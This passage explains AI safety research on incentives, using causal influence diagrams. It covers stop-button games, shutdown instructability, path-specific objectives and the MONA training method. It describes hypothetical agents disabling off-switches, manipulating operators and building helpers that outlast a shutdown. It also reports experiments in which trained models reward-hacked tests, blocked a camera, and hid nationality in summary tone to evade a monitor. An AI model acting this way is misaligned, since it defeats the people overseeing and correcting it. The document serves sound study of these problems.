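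If the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of θ, leaving the button alone is worth 6 − 10e. This is the machine's best option as long as e is below 0.5. At 0.5, a press carries no information about θ, and leaving the button alone and disabling it are both worth 1. Above 0.5, the machine disables the button, although the diagram has the same arrows.

### A control incentive that designers want

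The machine still has an instrumental control incentive on the button. Its best decision is to leave the button alone, which gives an expected utility of 6. If the button instead behaved as it does under "disable", nobody could stop the harmful tasks, and the expected utility would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

In the original example, where the machine disabled its button, the corresponding numbers were 9 and 5. Both examples have the same path, D → B → W → U, and the same gap of 4, although the original machine takes away the supervisor's choice and this one preserves it. The criterion shows that the machine's effect on the button matters to its utility, but not whether the incentive is welcome. Determining that requires working out the machine's best decision and then judging whether people would want it. A designer who removed every path from the decision through the button to the utility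 would also remove this machine's reason to keep the button.

The arrows from θ distinguish this proposal from indifference. A coin that influenced both the button and the utility undermined indifference's compensating reward, but in the off-switch game the same kind of fork, B ← θ → U, gives the agent a reason to keep the off-switch.

If we delete θ → B and let the supervisor press the button at random 40% of the time, leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and disabling it is worth 1. The machine now keeps the button only because disabling it takes effort. If disabling it took no effort, doing so would be worth 2, and the machine would choose it. The machine can learn about θ from a press only if the diagram includes θ → B, and even then, whether the press is informative enough depends on the numbers.

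### What human control requires

A machine could keep its off-switch and still leave people without real control, for instance by misleading them about when to use it. Carey and Everitt therefore define what control over shutdown involves. Their diagrams contain the path

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

D1 is what the agent does before the human decides whether to request a shutdown, H is that request, and D2 is the agent's response. S records whether the agent and any helpers it has built really shut down. U is the human's utility, on a scale where 0 is neutral.

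A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if an intervention sets H to "shut down", the agent and its helpers shut down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the human always requests a shutdown when, given what they can observe, shutting down is better than letting the agent continue.
- Caution: if the agent shuts down, the human's expected utility is at least 0.

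Without the caution requirement, an agent could take over a hospital's power supply so that switching the agent off would be disastrous. Even a vigilant human would then never ask it to shut down.

In the stop-button example, "leave" meets all three conditions if the supervisor never errs. If the supervisor errs 20% of the time, "leave" is still the machine's best option, so the machine has a reason to keep its button. But its policy is not shutdown instructable, because the supervisor lets a harmful task continue in 8% of cases.

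Carey and Everitt compare this property with three others. *Weak* shutdown instructability requires obedience only to requests that the human might actually make under the policy. A *shutdown-aligned* policy shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. A *non-obstructive* policy leaves the human at least as well off as a shutdown would, even if the human's values change and their requests change accordingly.

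A shutdown-instructable policy provably gives the human an expected utility of at least 0, as does a policy that is cautious and shutdown aligned. Every shutdown-instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, but the reverse holds only in the weak sense and under four conditions. The agent must be cautious, must not always shut down, and must control shutdown through D2. It must also be uncertain enough about the human's values that shutdown might be the better choice whenever the human requests it or fails to be vigilant.

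Obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction under every change that preserves the human's vigilance. Shutdown alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction under these changes. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they request. It still shuts down when it should, because it has inferred what they really want. But for a user who just wants to be obeyed, the chatbot's policy is worth −1, while shutting down is worth 0.

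Shutdown instructability doesn't exclude all manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant human would let it continue.

#### What the graph can show

All these properties belong to policies, and a causal influence diagram doesn't include the policy. An obedient chatbot and one that reverses every request can therefore have the same diagram.

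| Condition | What the graph can show | What needs the full model |
|---|---|---|
| No control incentive on the request | there is none if no path runs from D1 through H to the agent's reward | whether a path produces an incentive |
| Obedience | requests have no effect if no path runs from H to S | whether every request leads to a shutdown |
| Vigilance | what the human can observe | how the human reacts, and their utility |
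| Caution | nothing | the human's expected utility after a shutdown |
| Shutdown alignment | what the agent can observe before D2 | whether it shuts down in the right cases |
| Non-obstruction | which variables could affect the human's utility | the results under each change in values and behavior |

An arrow from D1 to S that bypasses D2 is a warning sign, because it could represent a helper that keeps running after the agent has stopped.

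#### Verdicts on four algorithms

Carey and Everitt use these definitions to assess three existing algorithms and a new one, constrained optimization, in which the agent maximizes its reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution.

| Algorithm | What it can guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | weak shutdown instructability | pursuing the normal task leaves the human vigilant and the agent able to obey; both requests stay possible; shutdown is always harmless |
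| Causal indifference | shutdown instructability | the agent's best policies leave the human vigilant and shutdown harmless; some obedient policy exists |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | shutdown alignment | the agent learns the human's values, knows what the human observed and controls shutdown; the human makes no needless requests |
| Constrained optimization | shutdown instructability | some policy meets the three conditions; the agent can tell which policies do |

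The two indifference methods have the same diagram but different guarantees, because only causal indifference makes the agent prepare to obey. Neither method stops an agent from manipulating its operator for reward. In Carey and Everitt's example, such manipulation leaves the human with an expected utility of −1/4, which is worse than shutting the agent down.

Constrained optimization is sound but close to circular, because vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the human's true utility, and designers who could write that down would have much less need for an off-switch. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer small or reversible effects. The definitions seem more useful than the algorithm, since they specify exactly what such approximations have to achieve.

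### Wrong beliefs and irrational people

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, relies on the agent's beliefs about the human. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an operator has one of three preferences. The agent can manipulate the operator into naming the next preference on the list, then correct for the shift. This earns more than 2/3, the value of asking honestly and obeying. But if manipulation shifts the answers differently than the agent believes, the same policy earns −2/3, while asking honestly still earns 2/3.

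The stop-button machine can go wrong in a similar way. Let p be the probability it assigns to θ = +10. It expects 10(p − e) from leaving the button alone and 20p − 11 from disabling it, so it leaves the button alone only if p + e is below 1.1. Suppose the supervisor errs 20% of the time (e = 0.2) and the machine wrongly sets p at 0.95. It then expects 7.5 from leaving the button alone and 8 from disabling it, so it disables the button. With the correct p of 0.6, it would expect 4 from leaving the button alone and 1 from disabling it.

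Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about U_a follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[ π′(U_a) ] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the human's presses become more erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which action to propose.

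*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* objects that people need an off-switch most when the agent's beliefs are wrong. In the paper's main example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the agent thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so no instruction can change its choice. The human loses 50 in 5% of cases, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases, and gains at most 2 in the others. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent sees no reason to follow it.

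If programmers hard-code obedience to that instruction, the human can expect a value of 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the situation where the instruction is available if it can. The paper therefore calls for a small, verified shutdown module that can override the agent and that the agent has some reason to keep even when the rest of its program is wrong.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that some disobedience is desirable. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a child turn on manual driving by accident. They prove that a robot that uses a correct model to infer people's preferences from their orders does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. It does better unless the people are perfectly rational.

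In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that were missing some of the features people cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred toward obedience but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey its first few orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keep obeying if it can't. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* replies that this check relies on the very model being checked. An agent that confuses shutting down with another action could seem to predict every order correctly and then ignore shutdown requests forever. Milli and colleagues make a good case about everyday orders, but the objection seems decisive for an emergency switch.

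*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to keep its off-switch when the human is only partly rational. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows why it isn't sufficient, pointing out that a noisy channel could turn a "yes" into a "no" or the reverse. For example, an assistant might think that a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Mishearing one answer in fifty lowers the value of asking to about 39.7, so the assistant books without asking.

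Neth also questions whether AI agents will always value information. The standard proof assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Some decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes lead agents to avoid information, and exact updating is too hard to compute in general.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note a limitation, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats as a third condition alongside calibrated uncertainty and human rationality. A robot that can learn about its objective in another way may disable the switch, learn, and then decide. Suppose the stop-button machine will discover θ before it finishes and can drop a harmful task without loss. Leaving the button alone is then worth 6 − 6e and disabling it is worth 5, so the machine disables the button once e exceeds 1/6 rather than 1/2.

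### When each side has private information

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a user's computer. The user knows which operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which system the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

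| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should allow the code only on the new system, for an average of 1. Under the best plan, the assistant runs old code without asking and asks about new code, for an average of 7/4. The user can then tell from the request which code the assistant has. Even with a perfectly rational user and a shared goal, the assistant sometimes bypasses the off-switch.

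Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without lowering the payoff if its observations add nothing to what the user's observations reveal about the situation, and that it never needs to defer if the user's observations add nothing to its own. Both are conditional independence conditions, so d-separation can establish them from the graph alone. In the file example, neither side's observation is redundant, so one has to calculate the payoffs.

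Between these extremes, giving people more information can make the assistant defer to them less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks first when the user knows only the first digit of the version number. When the user knows the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

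Communication has equally uneven effects. An assistant that can report everything it has observed can always defer. But when it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can make it switch from always deferring to almost never deferring.

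## Objectives that leave out chosen causal paths

The uncertainty approach works only if the agent has roughly correct beliefs about what people value. A less demanding approach lets the agent affect a sensitive variable, such as an off-switch or a person's opinions, but gives it no credit for the results.

Carey and colleagues applied this idea to social media in 2020. A program picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the diagram contains the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. The program may earn more reward by changing the user, for instance by making them more emotional if that makes their clicks easier to predict. The designers can't stop posts from influencing people, so they instead reward the program for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. Influenced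 opinions then have no path to the reward, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on them.

The predictions must not include the effect of changed opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest a prediction model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained on data from users who have each seen only one post.

In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman criticized the redesign because other variables can carry the same information as the user's opinions. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of posts about a health rumor at first, and on 70% after a week of reading them, having come to believe the rumor and become familiar with the topic. If the program has only ever observed these two changes together, its data fit two explanations equally well. A model in which belief causes the extra clicks predicts 40% for a user with the original opinions, so the program gains nothing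 by spreading the rumor. A model in which familiarity causes them still predicts 70%, so the program spreads the rumor as before. The diagram is the same in both cases, because the direct arrow from posts to predicted clicks includes the effect of familiarity.

### Delicate variables and a default action

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned the redesign into a general method. The designer first marks some variables as delicate, which means they are both subtle (it is hard to write a suitable reward for them) and manipulable (deliberate attempts to influence them can easily do harm). Political beliefs are an example, since designers may have no right to rank them. Another is the implemented reward function, since an agent that tampers with it can delete any penalty for tampering.

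The agent then counts only those effects of its action that bypass the delicate variables. Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action and Z a delicate variable. Z_ā is the value Z would have had under the default. The path-specific effect of a is

U_a[Z_ā] − U_ā

The first term is the utility if the agent takes action a but Z develops as it would have under ā. The second is the utility under ā itself. Since the second term is the same for every a, the agent can simply maximize

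E( U_a[Z_ā] )

The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual to detect an incentive. Here it becomes the agent's objective.

For an agent that acts repeatedly, the procedure at each step is:

1. Choose a default action and assume a policy for the agent's later actions.
2. Predict how Z would develop under the default.
3. For each available action, simulate the rest of the world with Z held to that prediction, and add up the rewards.
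4. Take the action with the highest total, observe the real result and repeat.

In the diagram, this removes every arrow into the future values of Z from the agent's actions and from the rest of the state. Both kinds must be removed because an action could otherwise affect Z by changing the rest of the state. The prediction in step 2 must not depend on the action being considered, or the action could again affect Z.

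Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the prediction. The most principled is a policy baseline, which simulates how Z would develop if a trusted policy chose the actions. A state baseline uses a rule for how Z usually changes. The simplest option is to hold Z at its present value.

Several earlier proposals fit this scheme. Planning with the current reward function scores the agent using the reward settings' present values, while a counterfactual reward function uses the values they would have under a baseline policy. The path test gives the same result for the scoring settings in both proposals, even though the values differ.

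### A button that the machine cannot gain by changing

In the stop-button example, the button B is marked as delicate and "leave" is the default. Every calculation then assumes that the supervisor presses the button with probability 0.4, whatever the machine does. The expected output is therefore 6 for every action. "Disable" and "press" are each worth 5 after subtracting 1 for effort, while "leave" is worth the full 6, so the machine leaves the button alone.

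Holtman's stop-button agent makes the same choice, but it plans with a diagram that omits B → W, the effect of the button on its work. The path-specific objective instead removes D → B, the effect of the agent's decision on the button. The agent then plans as if it could not influence the button, but it still expects a press to stop its work.

For example, suppose the machine can invest 5 before the supervisor acts, and this brings in an extra 7 if nobody stops it. With a working button, the investment has an expected value of 0.6 × 7 − 5 = −0.8. The table shows each kind of machine's expected utility. For the compensated machine, the compensation covers everything it loses when the button is pressed, including the 7.

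| Choice | Standard machine | Planning without a button, or fully compensated | Path-specific machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Leave and invest | 5.2 | 12 | 5.2 |
| Disable | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Disable and invest | 11 | 11 | 4.2 |

The standard machine disables its button and then invests. The machine that plans without a button leaves the button alone but invests, because it expects a gain of 2. The compensated machine does the same. Holtman's simulated factory similarly built machinery it would never use. Only the path-specific machine neither disables the button nor invests.

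The diagrams show part of this difference. Neither Holtman's planning diagram nor the path-specific diagram has a path from the decision through the button to the utility, so neither admits an instrumental control incentive on the button. Of the two, only the path-specific diagram keeps B → W → U, so only it admits positive value of control on the button. The path-specific diagram also allows the chance of a press to affect the investment decision, which Holtman's rules out whatever the numbers. The compensated machine's diagram has all these paths, but it doesn't show that the payment cancels their effects.

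The path-specific machine's choice depends on the numbers and on the baseline. If the supervisor pressed the button only 20% of the time, the investment would be worth 0.8 × 7 − 5 = 0.6, and the machine would accept it. If the designers held the button in its present, unpressed state, the machine would calculate a value of 10 for leaving the button alone and 12 for also investing. It would make the same mistake as the machine that plans without a button, even though its diagram still lacks D → B and keeps B → W.

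Expecting to be stopped can also give the machine a reason to bypass the button. Suppose it can spend 1 unit of effort on a helper that keeps working after a press, so that the output is always 10. The path-specific machine expects 9 with the helper and 6 without it, so it builds the helper. A machine that plans without a button expects 9 with the helper and 10 without it, so it doesn't. The diagram shows the bypass as a new arrow, D → W. To block this path, the designers would also have to mark the helper's response to the button as delicate.

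### A blocked path and a recommender system

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a small example. An agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. The agent can push the person into a river to clear the way.

A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and holds it at its present value. It therefore calculates that the short route would stay blocked even after a push, so it takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, because it now holds the person's position fixed in the river.

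The experimenters also scored the agents with a penalty of 11 for pushing the person, hidden from both agents. The standard agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent scored 1. When the path-specific agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short route, which lowered its average score to 0.9. A penalty for pushing would have been easy to add and would have solved this problem, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show that it is needed.

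The second test simulated a recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more loyal to the service when they click on an article, and more interested in the topics they see. A population of neural networks learns to choose articles, and every ten steps copies of the best networks replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues marked users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, since a service may reasonably earn loyalty by making good recommendations. They chose which networks to copy by scoring each one as if preferences had followed a baseline.

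Over 2,000 steps and 100 runs, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences compared with the unmodified system, the policy baseline slightly more than the other two. Accuracy and the rate of change in loyalty stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, and did so to some extent even when the articles were random. In this simulation, accurate recommendations show people the same topics more often, which strengthens their interest in those topics. The objective removed the incentive to change preferences, but much of the drift did not depend on it.

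### When ignoring an effect is safe

The method therefore needs a third condition, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A variable is stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a variable that is manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a hammer. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand influence from many directions. That seems optimistic for a service that chooses much of what a person reads, and Farquhar and colleagues themselves give an example in which the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to be radicalizing.

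A single bad outcome from ordinary behavior can prove that a variable is unstable, but proving that it is stable is much harder. Armstrong and Gorman's objection is a special case of this problem. If opinions share information with the clicks that earn reward, an agent may systematically influence those opinions without any incentive to control them.

The path-specific effect is also hard to measure. In a problem with several steps, an action may change a user's loyalty, which affects the reward directly and may also affect the user's preferences. To calculate the objective, designers must use the value loyalty would have under the new action for its direct effect on the reward, and the value it would have under the default action for its effect on preferences. No experiment can give one user both levels of loyalty at once. Designers can compute the effect in a simulator, but in the real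 world they need further assumptions. They also need a correct graph and a way to observe the delicate variables, which is difficult for beliefs and preferences.

### MONA, or planning one step at a time

A path-specific objective requires designers to know which variables are delicate. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), avoids this requirement by leaving out every path that runs beyond the next step. They designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behavior that its designers don't want. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps that work together, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the gap in monitoring.

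Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its present reward plus the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent in state s chooses the action a that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the future. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer considers useful. The overseer must not base the approval on what the action actually leads to.

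The diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning admits an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. A MONA agent's only utility nodes are the immediate reward and the approval, and both depend on the state directly after the action. In their theorem, Farquhar and colleagues state that the agent has control incentives on that state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. The proof uses the path test, which guarantees only that the later incentives are absent.

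The agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action. It gains nothing by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

### Easy tests, coded loan reports and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two training methods in three settings. In the first two, which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods gave the same rewards at each step. They differed only in whether rewards from the second step influenced what the model learned to do in the first step.

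In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs, MONA earned less reward in training but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

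In the second setting, the model summarized a fictional loan application and then approved or rejected the loan using only its summary. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always indicated the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses indicated it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

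The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the ordinary model scored higher. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 for both, on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the experimenters changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. The ordinary model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, for instance by stressing missing information. In one run, the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still hid it in the tone, so the monitor was not the cause of the hidden signals.

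The third setting is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both in. MONA agents didn't learn this strategy, and training with MONA also removed it from an agent that had used it every time.

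### The overseer's foresight

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summary to a separate, fixed model and used the result of its loan decision as the approval. The trained model learned to signal nationality to the fixed model. Although the trained model's own later decision no longer mattered, the approval had brought the outcome back into the reward. At the extreme, an overseer who lets each episode run to the end and approves actions according to the final reward recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

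Even a forecast can have this effect. In the stop-button example, suppose the effort is the immediate reward and the task output comes later. If the overseer's approval is just a prediction of the output, it is 6 for "leave", 10 for "disable" and 0 for "press". After subtracting the effort, the totals are 6, 9 and −1, the same as in the original problem, so the machine disables the button. An overseer who wants a working button can prevent this by rating "disable" less than 1 unit above "leave". The two cases differ in the function that determines the approval, but in both, the diagram has no path from the decision through the later output to the machine's reward.

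### What MONA costs

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can match the best policy for the original rewards if the approval equals the future reward that this policy would earn. If those rewards are flawed, however, that policy may use the tricks that MONA is supposed to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA does at least as well as perfect imitation of an expert when the approval comes from the expert's expected future reward.

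With human overseers, agents trained with MONA will usually get less reward than ordinarily trained ones, because they miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. For example, an overseer would probably not have approved a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the AI systems of the time and intended it for much more capable ones.

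Designers can recover some of the agent's ability by letting it optimize over several steps before relying on approval. In the camera experiment, longer horizons generally improved performance, especially when the approval was noisy, but they also made cheating more common. MONA also does not prevent one-step tricks, such as code that checks for each expected test and returns the stored answer. An agent might also begin a multi-step trick by accident because the first step looks good for other reasons.

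Writing good approvals by hand is impractical for complex tasks, so a learned model may have to supply them. Heath tested this in the camera setting in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behavior, another estimated the probability that it was part of cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two. The table compares the best run with results Heath calculated from the original researchers' data.

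| Training method | Episodes with cheating | Episodes with the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it rarely completed the task either. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the new results come from single runs. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and longer training could make the agent either competent or dishonest.

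## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

A designer can mark a button or a person's opinions as delicate only if the diagram has a separate node for them. Someone has to decide which parts of the world get their own node, which share one and which are left out. Two careful people can decide differently, and the path test may then give different results for the same machine.

### What makes a diagram accurate

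The 2019 comparison by Everitt, Kumar and colleagues contains thirteen diagrams. Seven show agents that act over several steps, including ordinary reinforcement learning, planning with the current reward function, reward modeling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The other six show question-answering systems. Besides supervised learning and the oracles, they cover three proposals:

- In debate, two systems propose answers to a question and attack each other's proposals, and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. Nobody has to wait a century to find out whether advice about the climate was good.
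- In iterated distillation and amplification, a weaker system answers simple parts of a hard question, the user combines the answers, and a stronger system trains on the result.
- In Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services, many narrow services use one another's outputs.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give two rules for an accurate diagram. First, there should be a path from X to Y if and only if changing X from outside could affect Y. Second, if X and Y are statistically related when certain other variables are known, those variables must not d-separate X from Y.

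Watching a system is not enough to check the first rule. In an example from Carey's thesis, a decision D is 0 or 1, W copies D, and the utility is W + D. Because W always equals D, the utility can also be written as 2D, with no arrow from W to the utility. Both diagrams give the same probabilities under every policy. But forcing W to 0 while D stays at 1 would lower the utility from 2 to 1. Only the diagram with the arrow predicts this drop and shows the instrumental control incentive on W.

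The rules still leave the modeler a lot of freedom. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues simplified their diagram of reward modeling by leaving out the reward model, so an arrow runs straight from the feedback to the reward. They had to include the human's preferences, because these are a common cause of all the feedback and make separate pieces of it correlated.

### A state node that hides tampering

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a modeler can use one state node per step to represent everything on the grid, including the two tiles that hold the reward settings. The only path from the first action to the second reward is then A1 → S2 → R2. An agent can earn reward along this path by delivering a diamond or by flipping the rock tile. The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the state, which the designer wants, but it does not distinguish tampering from other ways of controlling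 the state.

If the settings get their own node, Θ2, the flip has a separate path, A1 → Θ2 → R2, even though the agent and the grid are unchanged.

A diagram that merges the settings with the rest of the state also fails to show the effect of the remedy. An agent that plans with its current reward function uses the first settings to score the third state. In the merged diagram, this adds an arrow S1 → R3, but S3 → R3 has to stay because S3 also contains the rocks and diamonds. The path A1 → S2 → S3 → R3 is therefore present with or without the remedy. The merged diagram also cannot show the assumptions that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, because each of these is a missing arrow to or from the settings.

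Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that what counts as tampering depends on which part of the environment people interpret as the reward function, and on the conditions the user had in mind. Adding a separate node to the diagram does not settle this. In the gridworld, the agent should neither visit the tiles nor walk around the user to avoid a correction. But the same arrow, A1 → Θ2, represents the effect of flipping a tile and the effect of walking up to the user, who then corrects the settings, so a person still has to say which change is improper.

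### The terminal's signal and the terminal's metal

Holtman's terminal agent is indifferent to its terminal's digital signal but not to the terminal's physical parts, which belong to X, the rest of the world. Anyone who reads the signal node as "the terminal" will wrongly conclude that the agent has no reason to touch the terminal.

Suppose the agent can make 10 paperclips from its usual wire, or 12 if it melts down the terminal, so it melts down the terminal. Adding a separate node for the metal would show a path from the action through the metal to the paperclips and the reward. There would still be no path from the action through the signal to the reward. It is therefore correct both that the agent has an incentive to control the metal and that it has no incentive to control the signal.

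In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman considers a reward function that reads the paperclip count from the input registers of the agent's computer. The path from action through X to reward then covers three plans without distinguishing them: making paperclips, tampering with the counting sensor, and writing a huge number directly into the registers. The last plan might also wreck the agent's safety software.

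Holtman suggests capping the count, for instance at 5,000 per step, to limit what tampering can gain. Alarm sensors around the counter and the computer can then report any intrusion, and when they do, the reward function can subtract more than tampering could gain. In a finer diagram, the alarm would be a new node with an arrow to the reward. The cap would not appear in any diagram, because it changes only the function that computes the reward.

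### What the recommender's diagram leaves out

The 2020 redesign of a social media recommender rewards clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, so its diagram has no path from opinions the recommender has influenced to the reward. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that the diagram does not show where the prediction model came from.

For example, suppose the program chooses between an angry feed and a calm one. People who read the angry feed for a month become angrier and click on 60% of its posts, but they would click on only 30% if their opinions stayed the same. People who read the calm feed click on 45% of its posts, and their opinions don't change. The table shows what the model predicts for a new user.

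| Data used to train the prediction model | Angry feed | Calm feed | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who read one feed for a month | 60% | 45% | angry |
| Users who each saw a single post | 30% | 45% | calm |

Both versions have the same diagram. With the monthly data, the program benefits from the way people change, even though its reward is computed from their original opinions. If angry posts stopped changing people, new data would give a prediction of 30%, and the program would switch to the calm feed. Kenton and colleagues interpret this kind of adaptation as a sign that the program influences people in a goal-directed way. The developers here never tried to separate the effect of changed opinions from other effects, unlike in Armstrong and Gorman's objection.

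Adding a node for the old data would not reveal the problem, because today's posts cannot affect last year's users. The connection is that past and present users react to posts in the same way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only if the rules for the chance and utility nodes don't depend on one another. In the recommender, the rule for predicted clicks depends on the rule for how opinions change.

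### How readers received the comparison

When the 2019 comparison appeared, a forum reader objected that each node stands for a complicated function, which usually contains much more information about an AI system than the arrows do. The reader also thought that the diagrams split different systems into nodes in different ways, so comparing, for example, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with iterated distillation and amplification could be meaningless.

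Everitt replied that most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes. Everitt attributed the mismatch to the proposals themselves. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is roughly the idea that a machine should somehow infer preferences from actions, while iterated distillation and amplification is a training procedure specified in some detail. Drawing both as diagrams makes this difference noticeable. Everitt added that causal graphs have a precise formal meaning, and that it is surprisingly hard to give diagrams of information flow one.

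This defense of the diagrams is fair, but it means that nobody can compare these two proposals arrow by arrow. The comparison of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with reward modeling works better because both diagrams contain states, actions, preferences and some form of human feedback. The reader's point about functions also seems right, since changing the size of the compensating reward in the stop-button example changed the machine's behavior without changing the arrows.

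A later forum reader valued the more formal account of reward tampering but did not find the diagrams very useful, and doubted that one could derive safety problems from them when the modeler has so much freedom. Carey gave a similar but more favorable assessment in a 2024 thesis, concluding that the approach had helped organize and clarify ideas about safety, but finding only a handful of attempts to use it in practical experiments. To apply a path-specific objective to a recommender, for instance, designers need either the system's causal model of how it manipulates users or data on how preferences develop naturally. Carey notes that most leading systems did not use causal models and that the data may be expensive. He recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

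### An experiment for finding decisions and utilities

*Discovering Agents* tries to replace some of the modeler's judgment with experiments. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that exactly fits and blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

Their method gives every variable a second node, called its mechanism, for the rule that determines the variable from its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. The experiment then looks for mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms:

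1. Change the mechanism of one variable, X, in a way the system can learn about, and hold all other mechanisms fixed except that of a variable D. If D's mechanism changes, draw an arrow from X's mechanism to D's.
2. Repeat the change after cutting off X's effects on everything downstream. If D's mechanism still responds, X matters for its own sake.
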